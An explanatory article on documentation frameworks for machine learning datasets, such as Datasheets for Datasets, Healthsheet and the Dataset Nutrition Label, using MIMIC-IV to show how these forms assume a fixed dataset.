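# Documentation frameworks for machine learning datasets and their assumption of a fixed dataset

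## What dataset documentation is for

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. The examples form a dataset, such as photographs with names attached, sentences paired with their translations, or rows from a hospital's records. Dataset documentation accompanies the dataset and usually explains who made it and why, where the data came from, what each row or image represents, how the data was processed before release, and which uses suit it. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several standard forms for this documentation, including Datasheets for Datasets, the Dataset Nutrition Label, FactSheets, Data Cards and Healthsheet.

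A dataset's curator is the person or team that creates and maintains it, and usually also writes its documentation. The consumer is whoever chooses the dataset and trains or tests a model on it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) says documentation should make the curator think about assumptions and possible harms while building the dataset, and tell the consumer enough to choose well and avoid misuse. Designers of later tools have not agreed on what documentation is for. *From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 publications on dataset documentation and finds that they often appeal to the same goals, transparency and accountability, but differ widely on what good documentation involves.

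### From a hospital's records to a model

Suppose a research group wants to predict which intensive-care patients will die. The information it needs is in the hospital's record system, which was designed for treating and billing patients rather than for research. The record system is the source system here, meaning the database, device, website or process from which a dataset comes. MIMIC-IV, a public dataset from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a real example of how data gets from such a system to a model.

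The first step is extraction. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team drew up a master list of patients admitted to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022, then kept only the rows for people on the list. The team then prepared the data by merging the hospital's many tables into fewer, dropping the audit trails and replacing patient identifiers with random numbers. They also shifted each patient's dates into the years 2100 to 2200, using a separate offset for each patient. They chose not to clean the values, because they wanted the data to still look like real clinical data, although many curators would delete an impossible heart rate, for example, at this stage.

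Labelling pairs each example with the answer that the model should learn to give. For a model of mortality, the label is whether and when the patient died, which a hospital often does not know once the patient has gone home. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, therefore matched patients to the Massachusetts death registry by name, date of birth and social security number. Other people can also add labels much later. Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) note in *Healthsheet* that many health datasets are released without labels, which researchers then add for their own tasks.

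Then the curator releases the data. The MIMIC team exports its tables as comma-separated files and puts them on PhysioNet, a repository for medical data. To download them, a consumer takes a course in research with human participants and signs an agreement. The consumer then trains a model on their own machines. *ICU mortality prediction via multimodal learning on MIMIC-IV clinical data* describes one such model.

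The consumer now has files that lack much of the information needed to read them correctly. Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Dataset Nutrition Label* that the comma-separated format carries no metadata, or structured information about how to interpret the columns. MIMIC-IV, for example, has a table of medicines that nurses gave to patients, with one row for each dose. The hospital introduced the barcode scanners behind this table ward by ward between 2014 and 2016, so a patient from 2012 may have no rows because nobody had a scanner. A consumer who reads the blank as "no medicine given" will train a model on false information, and inspecting the table will not reveal the mistake. Somebody has to write down when the scanners were introduced as part of the data's provenance, the record of where the data came from and what people did to it on the way.

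### Snapshots, versions and streams

The files that the consumer downloads are a snapshot, a copy of the data at one moment that does not change afterwards. A version is one identified snapshot in a series that a curator releases under the same name. MIMIC-IV 2.0 came out in June 2022 with 315,460 patients. Version 2.1, released that November, left out 15,748 of them because the curators withheld them as a private test set. Version 3.0, released in July 2024, added data from 2020 to 2022 and brought the total to 364,627.

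Some changes between versions affect the labels. When the team linked the state death records for version 2.0, the number of intensive-care patients with a date of death rose from 8,223 to 23,844. Anyone who had used that column in the earlier version to identify patients who died within a year had been counting thousands of dead patients as survivors. Version 3.0 also accidentally changed the code numbers of some laboratory tests, and version 3.1 restored them three months later.

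A dataset is dynamic if its curator adds, corrects or deletes records after the first release. MIMIC-IV is dynamic, although each version of it is fixed. The name of a dynamic dataset therefore doesn't reliably identify its contents. In November 2024, the MIMIC team announced that its cloud tables without a version number in their names would switch from version 2.2 to version 3.1 on November 25. A researcher's saved query on those tables would still run but would return different patients. Documentation can also become outdated. The change log on the MIMIC website still lists version 2.2 as the latest.

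Streaming data arrives continuously, so the dataset has no natural end point. At the Boston hospital, software automatically copies laboratory results from the main record system to the bedside system. A model that read these results as they were copied would be using streaming data. Even basic descriptions of such data change. For example, Gebru and colleagues suggest that curators might report the number of records per second instead of the total.

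### What went wrong without it

The case for documentation in 2018 rested largely on models that had failed some of the people they were used on. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The paper also examined two collections of faces that researchers used as benchmarks, or standard tests, and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience.

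Overall accuracy on a skewed benchmark can hide a high error rate for a small group. If women are half of the darker-skinned people in Adience, they are about 7% of the whole dataset. A classifier could misclassify more than a third of them and lose only about 2.4 percentage points of overall accuracy.

A statement of who was in the benchmark would have warned a careful consumer. But Buolamwini and Gebru had to classify the faces by skin type themselves to get their percentages, and a curator who had never done so would have had nothing to report. Gebru and colleagues concede that finding a bias often requires demographic labels the curator does not have. *Gender Shades* therefore makes a strong case that someone should examine a dataset's composition, but a weaker case that filling in a form would have been enough.

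The wider worry is that the data a model learned from may not match the setting in which people use it. *Datasheets for Datasets*, in its later journal version, opens with this problem and adds that the consequences are worst in fields such as criminal justice, hiring and finance. The mismatch can exist from the first day, as when a hospital in another country adopts a model trained in Boston, or it can grow over time. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018), in *FactSheets*, describe dataset shift, in which the statistical relationship between inputs and labels changes and the model's performance decays. *Association between early post-insertion arterial oxygen tension*, a study of blood clots in critically ill adults, used version 2.2 of MIMIC-IV. Its records stop in 2019, so a model trained on that version would have learned nothing from the Covid-19 pandemic.

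Developers tended to find such problems late. According to Holland and colleagues, a team usually goes back to the data only after it has deployed a model and someone has noticed that the model treats a group badly. In their online survey, 47% of respondents said that they did some analysis of the data before building a model, and 74% said that their organisation had no explicit best practices for it. They acknowledge that the survey was small and leaned towards private-sector workers in America and Europe, so the figures are best treated as illustrative.

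### Borrowed models

Each of the first three frameworks took its form from an established kind of product information.

Gebru and colleagues, who circulated their first draft on 23 March 2018, modelled their proposal for dataset documentation on the datasheets that come with electronic components. A capacitor's datasheet lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need this information because real capacitors differ from the textbook ideal, and a difference that is harmless in one circuit can ruin another. They reasoned that a flaw in a dataset, like a faulty capacitor, can affect a whole system.

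The Dataset Nutrition Label followed in May 2018. It is modeled on the "Nutrition Facts" panel, which a 1990 American law made compulsory on many foods. Holland and colleagues were drawn to the panel's standard layout, which lets shoppers compare two packets when choosing. They cite surveys in which more than 80% of consumers said they looked at the panel, and about a third said they had stopped buying some food because of it. These figures are self-reported, and shoppers also found the "Daily Value" percentages confusing.

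FactSheets, from IBM Research, appeared in August 2018 and used the supplier's declaration of conformity as its model. In such a declaration, a supplier gives written assurance that a product, process or service meets a standard or regulation. The supplier normally does the testing itself, which distinguishes the declaration from a certificate based on an outside laboratory's tests. Arnold and colleagues applied the idea to whole AI services, such as online speech transcription, and not just to datasets.

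In all three models, a maker finishes a product, describes it and passes it to a buyer. A capacitor that has been sold does not change when the factory changes its process. A shopper cannot enter the kitchen where the soup was made, and does not need to. The maker can measure the capacitance or count the calories without knowing how the buyer will use the product. Hospital data fits this picture badly in places, since patients keep arriving and old entries turn out to be wrong. The designers had more than this analogy in mind, however. Gebru and colleagues also draw a parallel with clinical trials, where the lesson is about consent and who takes part. An AI service changes whenever its supplier retrains it, so Arnold and colleagues ask for a new FactSheet each time.

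Two related proposals date from the same period: Data Statements, by Bender and Friedman, for language datasets, and Model Cards, by Mitchell and colleagues, for trained models. The other two frameworks came in 2022. In February, Rostamzadeh and colleagues published Healthsheet, which adapts the datasheet's questions to medical data and draws on interviews with 21 experts. In April, *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) presented a layered summary for readers of different backgrounds, developed over two years with teams at a large technology company. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues report that California now requires developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their training data, and that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks for documentation with submissions.

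### Three assumptions

Picturing a dataset as a finished product on its way from maker to buyer suggests three assumptions that its documentation might rest on. These assumptions are an interpretation of the frameworks, whose designers did not list them. Each can hold for some documents and not others, so each must be stated precisely enough to check.

1. The dataset does not change. The document describes one snapshot, and its answers stay correct only if the data stays as it was when the curator wrote them. To check, imagine that the hospital adds a month of admissions. If some answers become false and nothing in the document would alert the reader, the document rests on this assumption.
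2. The consumer cannot reach the source system. The document treats the released copy as all that the consumer will ever have, and gives no route for querying the original records, extracting them afresh or getting an error corrected there. To check, imagine that a consumer finds a heart rate of 900, and look for anything in the document that would help to trace it back.
3. The curator can judge quality alone. The statements about quality come from the curator, who can make them without knowing the consumer's task. To check, imagine two consumers with different tasks, and ask whether the same answers would serve both.

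The last of these depends on fitness for use, which means quality relative to a particular task. For example, the MIMIC team left impossible heart rates in the data. These are a nuisance to someone predicting deaths, but they are the most useful rows in the table for someone building software that catches typing errors in medical records.

An author may state outright that a dataset is fixed, but more often the form's questions depend on that assumption. For example, "How many instances are there in total?" has a lasting answer only if the collection has stopped growing, whatever the question's author believes about datasets. An author may also relax the assumption, for instance by telling curators to issue a new document with each new version.

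The claim that a dataset does not change is easily confused with the claim that its consumers cannot change it. Only the second is true of MIMIC-IV, which went through five releases between June 2022 and October 2024, none of which outside researchers could edit. Consumers can edit their own downloaded copies, but those edits do not affect the released dataset. They can also report problems in a public code repository. Johnson and colleagues assess these reports and use them to improve the next build, so consumers may prompt changes that they cannot make themselves.

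## Questionnaires answered by the curator: Datasheets for Datasets and Healthsheet

A datasheet is a list of questions about a dataset, which the curator answers in ordinary prose. The journal version of *Datasheets for Datasets* has 57 questions in seven groups, each ending with "Any other comments?" The groups roughly follow the life of a dataset from the first idea to its upkeep after release. Healthsheet keeps nearly all of these questions and adds more for medical data. With either form, consumers learn only what the curator knows or can find out, and is willing to write down.

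### The seven groups of questions

The January 2020 text of *Datasheets for Datasets* advises curators to read every question before collecting any data, so that they notice problems such as missing consent while they can still fix them. Curators then answer the questions in stages. In the questions below, an "instance" is one item in the dataset, such as a photograph or a patient.

| Group | Two of its questions | When the curator answers |
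|---|---|---|
| Motivation | "For what purpose was the dataset created?" "Who funded the creation of the dataset?" | No set time, though the start of the project is the natural one |
| Composition | "Is any information missing from individual instances?" "Does the dataset identify any subpopulations (e.g., by age, gender)?" | After collecting the data |
| Collection process | "How was the data associated with each instance acquired?" "Were any ethical review processes conducted?" | After collecting the data |
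| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | "Was any preprocessing/cleaning/labeling of the data done?" "Is the software that was used to preprocess/clean/label the data available?" | After finishing these tasks |
| Uses | Which further tasks might suit the data? "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" | No set time |
| Distribution | "How will the dataset be distributed?" "When will the dataset be distributed?" | Before giving the data to anyone, inside or outside the organisation |
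| Maintenance | "Who will be supporting/hosting/maintaining the dataset?" "Is there an erratum?" | Before giving the data to anyone |

A consumer can use the motivation answers to learn what the curator was trying to do and judge how far their own task is from it. The funding question is meant to reveal financial interests. Rostamzadeh and colleagues give the example of tobacco companies that paid for research on lung cancer.

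Composition is the largest group, with 16 questions, and is probably the most useful to someone choosing between datasets. A developer building a tool for elderly patients can check from the age distribution whether the data includes enough old people. If values are missing, the curator should explain why. At the Boston hospital, a curator would mention here that the wards got their barcode scanners at different times. Other questions cover known errors, duplicate records and reliance on outside material such as web pages, which may disappear. The last few apply only to datasets that relate to people, which Gebru and colleagues interpret broadly enough to include a collection of film reviews, because people wrote them.

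The answers about collection help a consumer decide how far to trust the values. For example, a person's age may be self-reported or guessed by a model, and a developer might accept only the self-reported age as a label. The curator also explains who gathered the data, what they were paid, and whether the people described in it knew about the collection and agreed to it. These answers can also help researchers who cannot get the dataset. In January 2020, Gebru and colleagues hoped that such researchers could reconstruct the dataset from its datasheet, but the journal version refers only to "alternative datasets with similar characteristics". It also omits an earlier question about the resources that collection required and its carbon footprint.

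Consumers need the preprocessing answers to find out whether the curator removed information they need. The paper's example is text reduced to a "bag of words", which records the words in a document but not their order, so it can't be used for tasks that depend on word order. If the curator also kept the raw data, the datasheet should include a link to it.

In the uses group, the curator describes tasks that people have already tried with the dataset, others that might work and any to avoid. The curator also explains whether the way they made the dataset could lead to unfair treatment of some people, and what a consumer could do about it. Gebru and colleagues accept that no curator can foresee every use, so a consumer shouldn't assume that the curator approves of a task the answers don't mention.

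The distribution questions cover licences, fees, export controls and third-party restrictions, which together determine whether the consumer may use the data. The maintenance answers matter most to someone who plans to depend on the dataset for years, such as a company building a product on it. That company would want to know who maintains the data, how to contact them, where to find known errors and how it will hear about any updates.

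Gebru and colleagues say that they worded the questions to discourage yes/no answers. Most of the questions are still yes/no in form, but they are usually followed by a request for a description. A curator can ignore that request. In one of the paper's own example datasheets, the entire answer on whether the preprocessing software is available is "No."

### How the questions took shape

Gebru and colleagues developed the questions over about two years. They wrote a first list from their own experience of datasets that were biased or that people had misused, then tried it on two well-known datasets made by other researchers. One was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs for testing face recognition. The other was Bo Pang and Lillian Lee's polarity dataset, which contains strongly positive and strongly negative film reviews. The team chose these two largely because their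 creators had documented them so well that many of the answers were easy to find. This made the test fairly easy, since most datasets that need a datasheet lack such documentation, but it still exposed gaps, repetition and unclear wording in the questions.

Next, they gave the revised questions to product teams at two large American technology companies. They helped some of the teams fill in datasheets and noted which questions did not get the information they wanted. Meanwhile, the draft they had posted online in March 2018 drew comments from dozens of researchers, practitioners and policy makers, and a team of lawyers reviewed the questions.

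That draft ended with a group of questions called "Legal & Ethical Considerations", which covered consent, privacy guarantees, possible harm to the people in the data, and whether the dataset unfairly disadvantaged a social group. The product teams were more likely to answer such questions when each one appeared with the stage of work it concerned, so Gebru and colleagues broke up the group. They moved the questions about consent to the collection process, those about sensitive information to composition, and those about unfair treatment to a new group on uses. They do not explain why the teams had been reluctant, but engineers may have assumed that questions under a "legal" heading were for the legal department.

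After the lawyers' feedback, the final version also dropped a question from the 2018 draft about whether the dataset complied with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Most curators aren't qualified to answer that. The final version instead asks for facts that bear on compliance, such as whether anyone has analysed the dataset's potential impact on the people in it, and whether there is a limit on how long the curator may keep their data. A reader with legal training can use these facts to judge whether the dataset complies.

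Another question in the 2018 draft required curators to say whether their collection and processing had achieved the purpose they gave at the start, and to list the limitations if not. The final version has no exact equivalent, although its questions about errors and unsuitable tasks partly overlap with it.

This process gives good reason to think the questions are clear and working engineers can answer them. But "Datasheets for Datasets" does not report how many teams took part or how often they skipped a question. It also does not test whether datasheets help consumers choose better datasets.

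### A worked example: Labeled Faces in the Wild

The January 2020 text of *Datasheets for Datasets* includes a full datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, which researchers at the University of Massachusetts released in 2007. According to the motivation answers, its creators wanted to test whether software could determine if two photographs showed the same person when nobody had controlled the lighting, pose or clothing. The composition answers list 13,233 images of 5,749 people, 1,680 of whom appear in more than one image.

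For many consumers, the most important answer is the one on subpopulations, which lists 77.5% of the subjects as male, 83.5% as white and only 1.57% as aged 20 or under. A company that wants to recognise pupils at a school gate can rule out the dataset on the last figure alone. The creators did not have these figures when they released the dataset. Han and Jain produced them in a later study by paying three crowd workers to label each image.

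According to the preprocessing answer, the creators ran a standard face detector over news photographs, removed its false positives by hand and took each person's name from the caption. The detector finds few faces seen from the side. Security cameras often film people from awkward angles, so someone designing software for such cameras would learn from this answer that the dataset is of little use to them.

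Several answers are simply "Unknown", including whether an ethics board reviewed the project and whether anyone analysed its potential impact on the people photographed. Gebru and colleagues had not made the dataset and relied on a handful of published sources, but a bare "Unknown" could also mean that the creators themselves didn't know. The journal version specifies that the answers are unknown to the people who wrote the datasheet, so a consumer can see that it may be worth asking the creators in Massachusetts. Until it has an answer, a careful company would not assume that any review took place. Gebru and colleagues note that even a dataset's own creators may be unable to answer every question, and they recommend answering as many as possible rather than abandoning the datasheet.

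This datasheet also contains mistakes. It answers "Unknown" when asked whether the people in the photographs were notified, but two questions later it states that nobody explicitly informed them. A table gives the number of people as 5,649, but the correct figure is 5,749, the sum of the 1,680 people with several images and the 4,069 with one. The answer about harm describes the risk as minimal because the photographs were already public, while the next answer warns against using the dataset for high-stakes tasks such as law enforcement. These mistakes are small, but other curators will presumably make more of them, since the people who wrote this datasheet had thought harder about datasheets than almost anyone.

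### What a datasheet is not

Gebru and colleagues state in the January 2020 text that datasheets are not meant as verification or proof of a dataset's composition. Nobody checks the answers as part of the process, and the paper asks curators to be as "transparent and forthcoming as possible" because consumers have to rely on what they report.

A datasheet also does not demonstrate construct validity, that is, that the data measures what it is supposed to measure, but it may contain enough information to reveal a problem. For example, if the datasheet for a crime prediction dataset explains that the labels are arrests, a reader can see that arrests also depend on where the police patrol, even if the curator never thought of it.

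According to "Datasheets for Datasets", datasheets are not intended for tracking provenance or versions, although a curator who updates a dataset should update its datasheet too. Many of the questions concern where the data came from, but "provenance" probably has the stricter meaning used in database research, where it can involve tracing an individual value back through every operation that produced it, which a few paragraphs of prose cannot do. Datasheets also don't replace formal schemes for classifying datasets. Gebru and colleagues do not want software to write datasheets, because they want curators to reflect as they answer.

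There is some evidence that this reflection is useful. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite BookCorpus, a collection of books that companies had used to train language models. When Bandy and Vincent wrote a datasheet for it in 2021, they discovered several thousand duplicated books and a heavy skew towards certain genres. The questions seem to have worked here because they prompted Bandy and Vincent to examine the data rather than answer from memory, which could not have revealed the duplicates.

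### Adapting the questions for health data

Rostamzadeh and colleagues, a team at Google Research, thought the general questions missed much of what matters in medicine. They drafted a health version from the research literature, then discussed it with 21 experts. Seven had clinical expertise, six worked on machine learning for health, and others knew about law, privacy, bioethics or product development. Each received the draft at least three days in advance and talked to the team for 30 minutes to three hours. The team found some participants through referrals from earlier ones. This method, called snowball sampling, is a practical way to reach specialists, but it tends to produce a group of people who know each other and already care about the subject.

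When asked what made health datasets hard to use, the experts most often named unclear metadata, subjective labels and inclusion criteria (the rules for which patients get into the data). One participant had to go back and forth with data providers to learn whether "sex" meant sex at birth or self-reported gender. Another pointed out that a label such as "heart attack" might be based on a blood test or on symptoms, and that the choice could exclude women and ethnic minorities. A clinician said that X-rays from a particular neonatal unit would mean little to most people but something to a doctor who knew the unit, because some hospitals take only referred patients. The experts' concerns also varied with their jobs. Machine learning researchers were the main ones to raise composition and versions, while clinicians talked about devices, hospital sites and who was eligible for a study.

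Many of the additions to the questionnaire follow directly from these conversations. In a count by Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, Healthsheet has 83 questions in 11 sections. They broke each form down into the separate pieces of information it requests and found 47 in the datasheet and 67 in Healthsheet. All but one of the datasheet's 47 reappear in Healthsheet, so the adaptation adds about 20. Apart from a section on dataset versions, the most important additions are these:

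- **Inclusion criteria and accessibility.** The curator describes how the study recruited patients, which languages it used and whether disabled people could take part. The accessibility question reflects the team's work with data on multiple sclerosis, a disease that can cause tremor and poor eyesight. Patients with these symptoms may struggle with a smartphone app, so data from the app may say least about some of the people it was designed to help.
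- **Demographics.** The original datasheet already covers subpopulations. Healthsheet adds who assigned each patient to a category, and how. Ethnicity may come from the patient or from a member of staff who judged by appearance. The curator should also explain why the study recorded these categories and whether patients can correct them. Rostamzadeh and colleagues want particular care with race, because researchers have often treated it as a biological cause of illness when the real causes were social.
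- **Labels.** The curator says whether each label is a gold standard, such as a cancer confirmed by biopsy, or a proxy computed from other records. Acute kidney injury, for example, has several definitions, and two teams could label the same patient differently. If people did the labelling, the curator gives their number, background, instructions and pay, and explains how they settled disagreements.
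- **Devices and confounding factors.** A hospital might scan its healthy volunteers on one machine and its sick patients on another. A model trained on those images could learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease. A consumer cannot guard against this without knowing which machine produced which image.

The experts disagreed about a draft question on demographic disparity within the research team, which was included because a team's makeup can influence which diseases it studies. Rostamzadeh and colleagues compare sickle cell disease, which mainly affects Black people, with cystic fibrosis, which mainly affects white people. The two genetic disorders are similarly severe, but cystic fibrosis receives far more research money. Most participants wanted to keep the question. Four would have prioritised other matters, such as who was in the data and who labelled it, and two of those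 four wanted to change or remove the question. One said that a cystic fibrosis dataset would remain a cystic fibrosis dataset whoever made it. Rostamzadeh and colleagues chose to ask about both the curators' demographics and their expertise, but the completed example in their appendix includes only the question about expertise.

### Trials on three datasets

Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested the questionnaire on three public datasets. MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, covers 46,520 intensive-care patients at the same Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. MSOAC contains clinical trial data on multiple sclerosis, and Floodlight contains results from smartphone tests that people with the disease take. The team first answered the original datasheet questions, noted what was missing and added it to the draft. Once they had finished the new questionnaire, they answered it from the beginning.

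Healthsheet had to draw its answers from official websites, code repositories, papers and news articles. Only MIMIC-III came with summary statistics. Healthsheet assumed from Floodlight's website that the drug company Roche had funded the dataset. How each value had been acquired was among the hardest things to establish, even for MIMIC-III, which was chosen partly for its detailed documentation.

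Outsiders completed the Healthsheet for MIMIC-III, and they could answer many of the general questions well but left the health questions mostly blank. They explained, for example, that the hospital changed its record system in 2008 and that laboratory results appear twice because staff wanted to see them on the patient's chart. They could not find the inclusion criteria, the accessibility measures, the devices that measured heart rate or the backgrounds of the curators. They reported that 70.89% of patients were white but could not say who had recorded this or how. They left the section on labels empty because MIMIC-III has no predefined labels.

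The empty labels section points to a problem with the design. Subjective labels were one of the experts' main worries, but the curator of a dataset like MIMIC-III cannot describe labels that consumers add later. Rostamzadeh and colleagues hope that those consumers will write their own additions to the healthsheet, though they offer no way to ensure this.

One answer on the MIMIC-III form is wrong. Under the question of whether the curators excluded any patients during preprocessing, the form lists four exclusion criteria, including an age below 18 and an unplanned removal of the breathing tube. These criteria come from a separate study of patients coming off ventilators, which used a later dataset, MIMIC-IV. Anyone who trusted the answer would be badly mistaken about who is in MIMIC-III. The error supports the team's recommendation that a dataset's owners confirm every entry.

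### Why a curator would bother

All the participants in the Healthsheet interviews said they would use healthsheets if datasets came with them. Their answers may overstate how much they would use them, since the interviewers had designed the form and none of the datasets the participants used had one yet. Still, their reasons were practical. They expected to save time and to learn about a dataset's limitations before working with it for months.

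The benefits go mainly to consumers, however, while the curator does the work. One participant said that "we don't have good incentives in place right now" to give people credit for datasheets. Another observed that promotion committees value publications more than shared data, and suggested that they count the datasets a researcher has released. *Datasheets for Datasets* had 574 citations when Rostamzadeh and colleagues wrote up the study, but only a few of the citing works had produced a datasheet.

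Some participants did see advantages for the curator. One reported getting about ten emails a day asking where to find things in a dataset, and thought central documentation would reduce the number. Another compared datasheets to the documentation of open-source software, which programmers write because it is accepted good practice, not because they enjoy it. A third thought it fair to expect a datasheet from anyone who had worked hard on releasing a dataset, as long as it did not become the most time-consuming part of the project. That is a real concern with a questionnaire of 83 questions. The interviewers themselves called it very large and asked how to tailor it to different roles.

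One participant imagined having created a "very weird" dataset and wanting to hide the fact. Better templates or more free time would not persuade such a curator to document it. This participant expected that standard reporting and regulation might eventually make documentation compulsory. Another said that it would take "either a carrot or stick", and suggested that organisations could refuse data without the form. These are opinions from a small group, and the study did not test any incentives. But they fit what Gebru and colleagues saw in their product teams, where willingness to answer depended partly on how the form presented its questions.

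### Later adaptations for health data

Three later proposals revise the datasheet for medicine in different ways. *Datasheets for AI and medical datasets (DAIMS)* (Zargari Marandi, Frahm and Milojevic, 2025), from Copenhagen University Hospital, rewords the questions for medical staff and adds a 24-item checklist for cleaning a table of patient data. Software can check the first 15 items, such as whether each patient has a unique identifier, and a person checks the rest. The curator then reports a score out of 24. This departs from Gebru and colleagues, who did not want their questions treated as a checklist.

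A companion table, the data dictionary, defines every variable and gives its typical measurement error, such as ±5 mmHg for blood pressure. The checklist works best when the curator already has one study in mind, since it requires the last column to hold the outcome that the model will predict. Following it too literally could also do damage, because one item requires every value to fall within the range in the dictionary. The example dictionary gives white blood cell counts a range of 4 to 11, which is roughly normal for a healthy adult, so a patient with a serious infection could fail the check.

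Siddik and Pandit (2024), in *Datasheets for Healthcare AI*, bring back the legal judgements that Gebru and colleagues had removed. Their form has 55 fields in ten sections, including the laws that apply to the dataset, its level of legal risk and the likelihood of particular kinds of bias. The fields are machine-readable, so software can check whether a curator has filled them in. Most of the real datasets they found on Kaggle and Hugging Face lacked even basic documentation, so they tried the form on hypothetical ones. Their trial therefore does not show whether a real curator could fill in the legal fields. They also report finding no earlier approach adapted to clinical research, although Healthsheet had been available since 2022.

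The third proposal, *The Venus score for the assessment of the quality and trustworthiness of biomedical datasets* (January 2025), condenses the 57 datasheet questions and places more emphasis on medical devices, genetic ancestry and data governance under the EU's AI Act.

These forms can now also be compared with an outside standard, the consensus recommendations that the STANDING Together programme published in December 2024 in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*. Under the recommendations, every dataset behind a medical AI product should have documentation that lets regulators and buyers audit it, and a summary is valuable even when the company keeps the data private. The recommendations specify what the documentation should contain but not what form it should take.

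Heinke and colleagues divided the recommendations into 51 pieces of information and looked for each one in five documentation frameworks. Healthsheet covered 29, more than any other, and 13 appeared in none of the five. The missing items include the creators' competing interests and any bias that the labelling might have introduced. The second is debatable, because Healthsheet has a question about subjective information that could make labels inconsistent, so the count depends on how strictly one matches the wording. Heinke and colleagues had chosen Healthsheet to document their own large diabetes dataset, AI-READI, because of its focus on health, and they admit that they didn't know much about the alternatives at the time.

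## Computed summaries and warnings: the Dataset Nutrition Label

The datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild gives the wrong number of people, an error that counting the names with a program would have avoided. The first Dataset Nutrition Label, from 2018, used software for this kind of work. The software read the data, computed a set of summaries and displayed them beside a few written descriptions. Later versions compute much less, so today's labels consist mostly of what somebody chose to write.

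### The 2018 prototype

Most respondents to the project's survey worked in organisations with no explicit practices for analysing data. Holland and colleagues report that 59% of all respondents had learned to analyse data mainly through experience and by teaching themselves from tutorials, blogs and online competitions. The team wanted to give such people a ready-made first look at a dataset before they committed to it.

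The prototype has two parts, a label maker and a label viewer. In the label maker, a user selects the modules, or blocks of information, that suit the dataset. There are seven, and only the first is required. The software fills in as many fields as it can and marks those that a person must complete. It saves the result as a JSON file, a text format that both people and programs can read. The label viewer turns this file into a web page that looks like the nutrition panel on a food packet.

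| Module | What goes in | What the software computes | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Typed details such as the licence, release date and period covered | Little, apart from fields it can fill in itself | A list of basic facts, including the size and the percentage of empty cells |
| Provenance | Contact details for the data's source and for the dataset's author | Nothing | Whom to ask about the data |
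| Variables | A written description of each column | Nothing | A glossary of the columns |
| Statistics | The data | Missing values, most and least frequent entries, minimum, maximum, median and mean | Tables, grouped by type of variable |
| Pair plots | Two columns that the reader picks | The distribution of each and the linear correlation between them | Histograms and heatmaps that change with the choice |
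| Probabilistic model | The data, and a question from the label's author | A statistical model of the data, and synthetic records drawn from it | Charts of likely values, even for rare entries |
| Ground truth correlations | A column, and an outside dataset that the author trusts, such as a census | The correlation between the two | A heatmap |

Holland and colleagues rate manual effort as high for the first three modules and low for statistics and pair plots. They consider the probabilistic model the most subjective module because the author chooses which queries to run. It uses BayesDB, an open-source system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that infers how a table's columns depend on each other. Pair plots give readers more freedom, since they can compare two columns that the author never thought to compare.

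The team also hoped that a label might one day let outsiders audit a secret dataset without seeing it. But the most informative modules show detailed distributions, which could let a determined reader approximate the underlying records. A company worried about that would probably publish only the written modules.

The prototype handled only tables with fewer than 10,000 rows. That excludes photographs, free text, and MIMIC-IV, which has hundreds of thousands of patients. Holland and colleagues chose these limits to keep the first attempt manageable and left open whether one label could work across very different kinds of data.

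### What it revealed about payments to doctors

The demonstration used Dollars for Docs, a database from the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. It covers payments that drug and device companies made to American doctors and teaching hospitals between August 2013 and December 2015. The federal agency that runs Medicare released the original records, and ProPublica standardised the names of products and companies. The published label describes a table of 500 rows and 18 columns, with 5.2% of the cells empty.

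A reader can quickly learn a good deal from the statistics. One drug, the blood thinner Xarelto, accounts for 200 of the 500 rows. The median payment is $14, but the mean is about $134 because a few payments are as high as $5,000. ProPublica's column of standardised product names has 16 gaps, but the column of original names has none, so someone using the data could fill the gaps from the original names.

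The statistics also conflict with the written part of the label. The metadata gives the period as August 2013 to December 2015, but every row that has a year is from 2014. The description refers to drugs and devices, but every row that records the type of product is for a drug. This is probably because the written fields describe the whole database and the statistics describe a 500-row extract. The extract also includes only four companies, so Xarelto may be prominent because of how the team took the sample rather than how the industry spends its money.

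Holland and colleagues illustrate the pair plots with an imagined specialist who wants to predict marketing spending in each state. Comparing state with payment amount shows the strongest association for California and New York. This is unsurprising because both states are populous, and they expect the specialist to adjust for population next. The probabilistic model estimated where payments for a particular drug were likely to go, and New Jersey stood out for Xarelto. Holland and colleagues say such results flag the "what", and they leave the specialist to find out why.

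The last module compared payments with 2010 census data. Payments were slightly higher in zip codes with more white residents and slightly lower in rural ones. Adjusting for population gave a similar pattern.

### How a census comparison exposes a proxy

A proxy variable is a column that contains much of the same information as another. A model can infer race from a proxy even after its developer has deleted the race column, and the developer can't detect this by looking at the proxy alone.

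Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will miss appointments. It holds no data on race, but it does record whether each patient books online. The clinic groups its patients by zip code and looks up the population of each area. These figures are invented:

| Zip code | Patients who book online | Black residents now | Black residents at the last census |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 30% |
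| B | 46% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| D | 38% | 40% | 40% |
| E | 26% | 50% | 30% |

The Label's module uses the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two columns follow a straight line. The calculation starts by multiplying each area's distances from the two column averages. Area A is 10 points above the average for online booking (40%) and 20 points below the current average for Black residents (30%), which gives −200. The five products add up to −560. Dividing by the square root of 336 × 1,000, the sums of the squared distances in the two columns, gives −0.97. Online booking falls almost in a straight line as the share of Black residents rises, so a model that treats offline patients as unreliable would mark down neighbourhoods with more Black residents.

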